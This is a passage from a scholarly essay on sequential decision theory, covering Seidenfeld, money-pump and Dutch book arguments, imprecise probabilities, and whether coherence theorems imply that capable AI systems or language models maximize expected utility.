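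Seidenfeld accepts that the normal and extensive forms of a decision can differ. The tutorial warns that they will generally not be equivalent for agents with imprecise probabilities, and he had already defended the distinction in *When Normal and Extensive Form Decisions Differ* (1994). With Kadane and Schervish he returned to the value of information in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), which includes cases where agents in effect accept a loss to avoid free evidence. Such cases can also arise with precise probabilities. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth points out that Good's theorem assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Expected utility maximizers who are unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Their reason resembles that of the agent in the tutorial, who does better by avoiding information because of what it would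 do after receiving it.

### Hammond's consequentialism and McClennen's resolve

For Hammond, the tutorial's tree would count against Levi's agents as much as the Allais tree counts against agents who give up independence. He starts from the idea that "acts are valued by their consequences" (Hammond 1988, quoted in Levi 1991, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*). If only consequences matter, an agent who can reach the same consequences in two trees should not choose differently because one tree splits the decision into steps. Hammond therefore requires choices in extensive form to match choices in normal form. He proves that, given some technical assumptions, sophisticated agents who meet this requirement must maximize expected utility.

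Seidenfeld disagrees with Hammond about the requirement itself. He holds that a plan the agent can predict it will abandon is not one of its options, so the agent does nothing wrong by failing to carry it out. This defence protects Levi's agents, but it also means that Seidenfeld cannot fault agents who violate independence merely for departing from the best plan, so he needs the swap.

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, finds the defence unsatisfying. She considers an agent with Allais preferences who will have an 11 percent chance to choose between a million dollars and G. At the outset the agent would like to plan on G, but it knows that it would take the million, so it will pay a small fee to bind itself to G if it can. Whatever happens, it then ends up poorer by the fee than if it had chosen G without binding itself. Thoma reads Seidenfeld as replying that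 choosing G without the fee was never available to this agent. But it was unavailable only because the agent always acts on its present preferences among gambles, and Thoma argues that this policy needs its own defence.

The reply leads to a dilemma for anyone who wants to derive independence from the demand that agents serve their own ends. If an agent's preferences among gambles are part of its ends, it does nothing wrong by acting on them, even if it pays the fee. On this view, someone who badly wanted certainty could even choose a sure thing that is worse than a gamble in every state. If only outcomes matter, paying the fee is clearly a mistake, but the agent can avoid it and keep its Allais preferences by taking G when the time comes, against its preference for the million. Thoma concludes that neither view makes independence a requirement. This is a serious objection to arguments from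 sure loss, but Thoma's claim that Seidenfeld thinks such agents are not irrational needs qualifying. Seidenfeld excuses them for failing to follow a plan that they would have abandoned, but he still finds them incoherent because of the swap.

McClennen also thinks the agent should keep its preferences and avoid the fee. His "resolute" agent adopts the plan it likes best at the outset and carries it out, adjusting its later preferences to the plan, so it takes G because it planned to. Such an agent satisfies Hammond's requirement that planning and choosing agree, but avoids his conclusion by not being sophisticated. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, proposes a compromise called "wise choice", which combines foresight with the possibility that preferences will adapt to a plan. Wise agents need not always choose as they would in normal form, and their past may affect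 their current preferences.

Resolve requires more of some agents than of others. The agent with Allais preferences has to turn down a million dollars that it would otherwise prefer to G. In the tutorial's tree, Levi's agent only has to keep a ticket that E-admissibility permits it to keep. If it drops the cautious tie-break and follows its plan, it gets the result it wanted in advance without choosing against any preference.

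### Does the swap principle beg the question?

McClennen objected in 1988 that sequential coherence assumes too much of what Seidenfeld set out to prove. Anyone who violates independence denies that replacing a prize in a lottery with one they value equally always leaves the lottery's value unchanged. The agent with Allais preferences values G and 650,000 dollars equally, yet it prefers an 11 percent chance of G to an 11 percent chance of the money. It is hard to see why the agent should accept the same swap merely because the agent, rather than chance, makes the final selection.

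Seidenfeld answered in his rejoinder with a proof that an agent is sequentially coherent if it has an ordering over plans, reasons backwards, and keeps its preferences stable throughout. He considers two plans that differ at a single later choice, where one selects G and the other selects the 650,000 dollars, in a tree whose only other option is worse than either plan. At the later choice, the agent is indifferent between G and the money, so both selections are admissible. Seidenfeld infers that both plans are admissible at the outset. If so, an agent with an ordering must be indifferent between the plans, and must treat them alike in any other tree. Repeating this step extends the result to plans that differ at several choices.

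Rabinowicz denies that a tie at the later choice implies a tie at the outset. Suppose the agent follows its plan unless it has a reason to depart from it. It can then count on selecting G. Because it prefers an 11 percent chance of G to an 11 percent chance of the money, only the plan with G is admissible. An agent that expects to break the tie at random can't count on carrying out either plan, so neither is available to it.

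One could relax the standard and call a plan available if the agent might carry it out. Both plans then offer the same prospect, a 5 percent chance of 5 million dollars and a 5.5 percent chance of 650,000 dollars, and both are admissible. But the value of a plan then depends on what else the agent could choose later. Without G in the tree, the plan to take the money is worth only an 11 percent chance of 650,000 dollars. The proof requires a single ranking of plans that holds for every tree, and the agent can't form one.

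Seidenfeld (2000) replies in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* with an argument about stability. He considers an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries but prefers a mixture containing one to the same mixture containing the other. Using tie-break rules to test for indifference, he shows that if the agent reasons backwards, its preference between the lotteries must change at certain later choices. The agent's indifference is therefore unstable, and Seidenfeld's proof applies only to agents with stable preferences. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, clarifies the notion of stability to meet this objection.

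Suppose the agent plans to select G, and someone raises the alternative to $650,001. The agent will now take the money when the choice arrives, so its prospect at the outset worsens from a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $650,001. It would pay to have the extra dollar withdrawn. A defender of Rabinowicz's position can say that the tie was genuine, since one dollar was enough to break it, and that the plan only settled what to do in a tie. A defender of Seidenfeld's can answer that an agent who cares so much about how it will break a tie is hardly treating the two options as equals.

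Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, also treats the central issue as how to model an agent's future choices between branches to which it is indifferent. Steele finds Seidenfeld's argument, understood in these terms, much more persuasive than its critics thought, though it can still be resisted. Steele also criticizes Hammond's argument and offers a version based on sure losses for readers who think such losses matter. For those who don't, Seidenfeld's argument is the relevant one, because it separates theories that relax independence from those that relax ordering.

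Someone who accepts Rabinowicz's account of plans can reject sequential coherence without contradiction, so the proof does not compel an opponent.

### A money pump for ambiguity aversion

The 1988 result applies to agents with complete preferences over lotteries with known chances, and it relies on a strong form of backward induction. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, cite it as one of several forerunners and look for an argument that assumes less. Their argument concerns agents who have a complete, transitive ordering and, like many of Ellsberg's subjects, prefer bets with known chances. They conclude that such agents will give up, for no gain, something they could have kept.

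Suppose the agent prefers a bet on heads to a bet on E, and a bet on tails to a bet against E, and will learn whether the coin matches E. If the coin matches, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on E, and a bet on tails pays the same as a bet against E, so the agent loses both preferences. If the coin doesn't match, a bet on E pays the same as a bet on tails, and a bet against E pays the same as a bet on heads. By completeness, the agent must then find tails at least as good as heads, or heads at least as good as tails. In the first case it no longer prefers the bet on heads to the bet on E, and in the second it no longer prefers the bet on tails to the bet against E. Whatever it learns, the agent will lose at least one of its original preferences.

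The pump exploits this. Under Γ-maximin, with the probability of E again between 0.25 and 0.75, a bet on heads is worth 0.5 and a bet on E is worth 0.25. Give the agent a bet on heads that carries a penalty of 0.01. It can pay another 0.01 to keep the bet and receive no further offers. Otherwise it learns whether the coin matches E and may then exchange its bet for a bet on E with no penalty. After either result, the lowest expected utility is 0.24 for its own bet and 0.25 for the bet on E, so it would exchange. The agent foresees this at the outset and compares the bet on E, worth 0.25, with the 0.48 it would have after paying. So it pays, although it could have kept its original bet for nothing by declining every offer.

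The agent does not need to assume, as it must in standard backward induction, that it would choose rationally after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson give variants for agents who ignore their future choices altogether. A resolute agent could still escape by declining to pay and then declining the exchange, and Elga and Gustafsson cite other work for replies to that defence. They also acknowledge that showing an exploitable agent to be irrational takes further argument, including a proof that suitable agents without ambiguity aversion are safe from such pumps.

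The argument does not apply to Levi's agents, because with these probabilities E-admissibility yields no preference between a bet on heads and a bet on E. An agent who learns that there is no match also need not rank heads against tails. For agents with incomplete preferences, Elga and Gustafsson rely on separate money pumps that Gustafsson has proposed.

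## What Dutch books and money pumps leave open, for people and for AI systems

Elga and Gustafsson showed that an agent that follows Γ-maximin may pay to keep a bet it could have kept for nothing. But as Seidenfeld points out in the 2007 tutorial, no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it. The agent accepts a bet only if the bet's lowest expected payoff across the probabilities in its set is at least zero, the payoff of not betting. Any finite collection of bets it accepts therefore has an expected payoff of at least zero under each of those probabilities. A collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected payoff under all of them, so the agent can't have accepted every bet in it.

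An agent who follows Γ-maximin violates independence but is safe from Dutch books, so avoiding Dutch books doesn't require maximizing expected utility. The proof that such an agent is safe doesn't rule out Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, because it covers only choices between a bet and not betting, and the agent in their pump already owns a bet.

### What de Finetti's theorem leaves open

De Finetti proved that an agent who buys and sells at the same prices is safe from a guaranteed loss on every finite set of trades if and only if those prices are expected values under some probability. An agent can meet this standard and still leave most probabilities open. In Seidenfeld's example, someone prices four bets on a die as if it were fair, at 1/6 for a 1, 1/3 for "3 or 6", and 1/2 each for "1, 2 or 3" and "1, 2 or 4". These prices settle the probabilities of only 22 of the 64 possible events.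 The price of "4 or 6" has to be 1/3, but the price of a 6 alone can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

De Finetti's theorem is also limited to bets the agent commits to at one time, so it does not require the agent to update by Bayes' rule. A bet on rain can be made conditional on the forecast, so that it is called off and all money returned unless the forecast predicts rain. The price the agent names for this bet today has to equal the probability of rain given that forecast. Suppose the agent names 0.7, and tomorrow, after the forecast has predicted rain, prices a bet on rain at 0.5. The prices on each day can be coherent. A bookmaker who knew about the change in advance could sell the conditional bet at 0.7, buy it back at 0.5, and add a side bet on the forecast to guarantee a profit. But that strategy combines choices the agent makes at two different times, so the theorem does not apply to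 it.

Coherent prices may not reveal what the agent believes, either. In *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (1990), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane trace the problem to money whose value depends on what happens. Suppose a farmer thinks a good and a bad harvest are equally likely, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her after a bad one. If she pays x for a ticket that returns 1 dollar after a good harvest, she either gains 1 − x dollars or loses x dollars when each is worth double. The price is fair when ½(1 − x) = ½ · 2x, so x = 1/3. A ticket on a bad harvest has a fair price of 2/3. The prices add up to 1 and permit no Dutch book, but anyone who reads them as probabilities will wrongly conclude that she thinks a bad harvest is twice as likely as a good one.

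In general, let P give the agent's probabilities, and let P* be any other probability that rules out the same states. If we replace P with P* and multiply the utilities in each state by P/P*, the product of probability and utility doesn't change in any state, so every option keeps its expected utility and every choice stays the same. For the farmer, P* could be 1/3 for a good harvest and 2/3 for a bad one. The multipliers are then 3/2 and 3/4, which make a dollar worth 3/2 in both states. She therefore makes the same choices as someone who thinks a bad harvest is twice as likely as a good one and values money equally either way. That description is wrong in her case, although it has the appeal of keeping the value of money constant.

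De Finetti required probabilities to add up only over finitely many events, which allows some strange beliefs. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between two ways of picking a positive whole number. If the coin lands heads, every number has probability zero, although one of them is certain to be picked. If it lands tails, 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has probability 1/4, and so on. An agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 but will conclude that the coin landed tails whichever number it learns. This is called non-conglomerability. A bookmaker would need a separate conditional bet for every number to exploit it, and de Finetti's coherence covers only finitely many bets at once.

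### The argument about capable AI systems

In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving system must maximize expected utility to avoid "vulnerabilities", which would cause it to waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky later defended a similar view in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, appealing to a family of theorems. He argued that if an agent never does worse by its own standards than it could have done, we can describe it as weighing utilities by probabilities.

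Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's start from axioms and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they restrict only degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated by other policies only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes are already complete and transitive.

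One critic replied to Thornley with his own theorem, which says that an agent's preferences contain no cycles if it has a price for exchanging any situation for any other and no series of exchanges drains its money. He acknowledged that an agent with a price for every exchange already has complete preferences. He thought Thornley was holding informal summaries of theorems to an unreasonable standard, but agreed that completeness was open to doubt.

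Thornley's main example is an agent that prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. In the case of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, A+ is the egg with a dollar, A is the egg alone and B is the album. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar, trades them for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone, so it ends up a dollar worse off. Its preferences permitted both trades but did not require either.

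The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own choices. Suppose the agent turns down X and then chooses between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding Y when it likes Z even less. But then it would like both less than X, and with foresight it would have taken X.

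### A money pump for completeness

In 2020, Gustafsson wrote that it seemed impossible to establish completeness with arguments of this kind. Two years later, *Money-Pump Arguments* offered such an argument. We can restate it with an agent that owns the egg and knows it will get up to four offers. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, and a few dollars wouldn't change that.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
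|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the egg, pays $1 | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Keeps the egg, pays $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Gets the album for the egg | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Gets the album for the egg, pays $1 | Keeps the egg, pays nothing |

At offer 4 the agent might accept or decline. At offer 3 it can have the album for free. If it declines, it might end up with the album and a dollar less, and it can't get anything it prefers to the album, so it accepts. At offer 2 it is therefore choosing between the egg at a cost of 2 dollars and the album for free, and it might take either. If it declines offer 1, it might then pay 2 dollars for the egg instead of 1, and it can't get anything it prefers to the egg at a cost of 1 dollar. So it accepts offer 1 and pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for nothing.

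This is a stronger argument than the one with two trades, because the agent's caution leads it to pay at the first offer. Thornley's rule still blocks it. An agent that has turned down the free album won't pay for it at offer 4, and one that has refused to pay 1 dollar for the egg won't pay 2, so the agent can decline offer 1 without risk.

Gustafsson's argument excludes the rule by assuming that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available. On this view, an offer the agent has already refused is like a sunk cost. An agent that owns the album and has never owned the egg may trade the album for the egg, so an agent that gave up the egg and a dollar yesterday should be free to do the same. I find it hard to see why a capable AI system would have to share this assumption, since remembering what it has refused saves it money. But that isn't enough to reject the assumption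 as a claim about rationality, and a system that keeps track of refused offers is no longer choosing only by its preferences among the remaining options.

Seidenfeld's results bear on both sides. His 1995 theorem with Schervish and Kadane helps Thornley, because it shows that incomplete preferences can be orderly enough for a set of probabilities and utilities to represent them. But the agents in his 1988 argument decide by looking ahead, as Gustafsson's do. Sequential coherence also does not protect an agent from this pump, because the agent is not indifferent between the egg and the album. Thornley doesn't cite Seidenfeld, but *Money-Pump Arguments* lists both the 1988 paper and the 2000 reply to Rabinowicz.

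Thornley also suspects that if the argument for completeness fails, so do the money pumps for the other axioms, since Gustafsson's versions assume completeness, but this goes too far for independence. Gustafsson has an argument for a weaker version of that axiom, which forbids preferring X to Y while also preferring a mixture of Y and Z to a mixture of X and Z with the same probabilities. The agent with Allais preferences violates it. Because the agent prefers to plan on the gamble G but prefers the million when the time comes, it always ends up following one plan while preferring another that was available. The argument doesn't assume completeness, so an agent can't defend such preferences by pointing out that it has no preference between some other options. This favours Seidenfeld's choice to keep independence and give up ordering.

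### Sharp probabilities and picking

Critics of sets of probabilities also have an argument about betting. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025) gives a version in which a bookmaker offers a ticket for 1 pound that pays 3 pounds if a tennis player wins her match. A second bookmaker then offers a 1-pound ticket that pays 3 pounds if she loses. Anyone who buys both makes a pound whatever happens. An expected utility maximizer never declines both, because the first is worth buying if the player's chance of winning is above 1/3 and the second if it is below 2/3.

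If the agent's probability for a win ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, Γ-maximin requires it to decline each ticket, since each has a lowest expected profit of −0.25. E-admissibility and maximality permit this but do not require it. Pettigrew credits Seidenfeld with the reply that a sure loss indicates irrationality only if a theory requires it. In 2010, Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue that an agent should have a single, or sharp, probability for each event. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's argument does not establish its conclusion.

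An agent could avoid declining both tickets by always using the middle of its range, but *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a forum post on Elga's argument, explains why this is an awkward defence. If the midpoint is 45 percent, the agent has to value a 100-dollar ticket at exactly 45 dollars. Anyone who doubts that rationality demands a probability of exactly 45 percent should be equally doubtful that it demands that price. Thornley's approach suggests a less demanding rule, which is to buy the second ticket after declining the first. The objection is again that someone who had never been offered the first ticket would be free to decline the second.

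Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, offer a criticism that doesn't depend on a series of offers. They ask which "picking strategy" a decision rule recommends to an agent that doesn't yet know which decision it will face. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two decisions. In each, it can take 10 pounds or a bet that pays 20 pounds if it wins. The bet wins if X is false in the first decision, and if X is true in the second. The agent consults two experts, who give X probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and it values money in proportion to the amount.

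| Strategy | Expected payoff, first expert | Expected payoff, second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Take the £10 in both | 10 | 10 |
| Bet in both | 10 | 10 |
| Bet only in the first | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Bet only in the second | 7.5 | 12.5 |

E-admissibility permits both options in each decision taken alone. But it rejects the first two strategies, because neither is best under either expert's probabilities. The agent has to choose as one of the experts would. Pettigrew and colleagues generalize this by proving that if the decision the agent will face is independent of the state of the world under every probability in its set, the permitted strategies are those that almost surely maximize expected utility for a single probability in the set. Picking at random among the permitted options is often ruled out too.

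Maximality is more lenient here, since no single strategy has a higher expected payoff under both experts' probabilities than taking the 10 pounds in both decisions. It gives the same result as E-admissibility only under stronger conditions, such as a precise probability spread over a wide enough range of decisions. Γ-maximin does worst. In a version of Ellsberg's bets with a small bonus for making the unpopular choices, its choices yield an average of 5 pounds whatever the colour of the ball, while the opposite choices would yield 6, so by its own standard the opposite choices are better.

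This may be a better argument than the money pumps for expecting capable AI systems to maximize expected utility. A developer who trains a system settles in advance how it will behave in many situations, which is much like choosing a picking strategy. But the argument does not restore completeness. The agent in the table still has no preference between the bet and the 10 pounds in either decision, and would not pay to have one instead of the other. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that one might doubt the value of coordinating choices when only one of them will arise. They cite Seidenfeld's work on both sequential choice and independence for sets of probabilities. His distinction between normal and extensive form also matters here, because a picking strategy is a plan made in advance, and an agent that chooses only when a decision arrives has not adopted one.

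A similar dispute has reached online forums about AI and effective altruism, where *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* asks why anyone would reject sets of probabilities, or reject maximality as the rule for acting on them. One answer was that the complete class theorem points strongly towards expected utility, while nothing comparable points towards maximality. The claim about maximality is hard to dispute, since maximality can permit options that are best under no probability. Against the claim about expected utility, Thornley objects that the theorem assumes completeness. Pearce's theorem, which Seidenfeld uses to extend de Finetti's idea of sure loss from prices to choices, supports a more modest conclusion. An agent is penalized for choosing an option that is best under no probability, but doesn't have to use the same probability for every choice.

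### Do language models have utility functions?

Whether existing AI systems have complete preferences is partly an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitted utilities to the answers. Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility.

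These results are evidence that the models' answers aren't arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence that the models' preferences are complete, because the models had to choose one outcome from each pair. A model that picks the egg half the time and the album half the time could be indifferent between them or could have no ranking of them. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to the egg could distinguish these cases, provided the model reliably takes the egg with the dollar over the egg alone.
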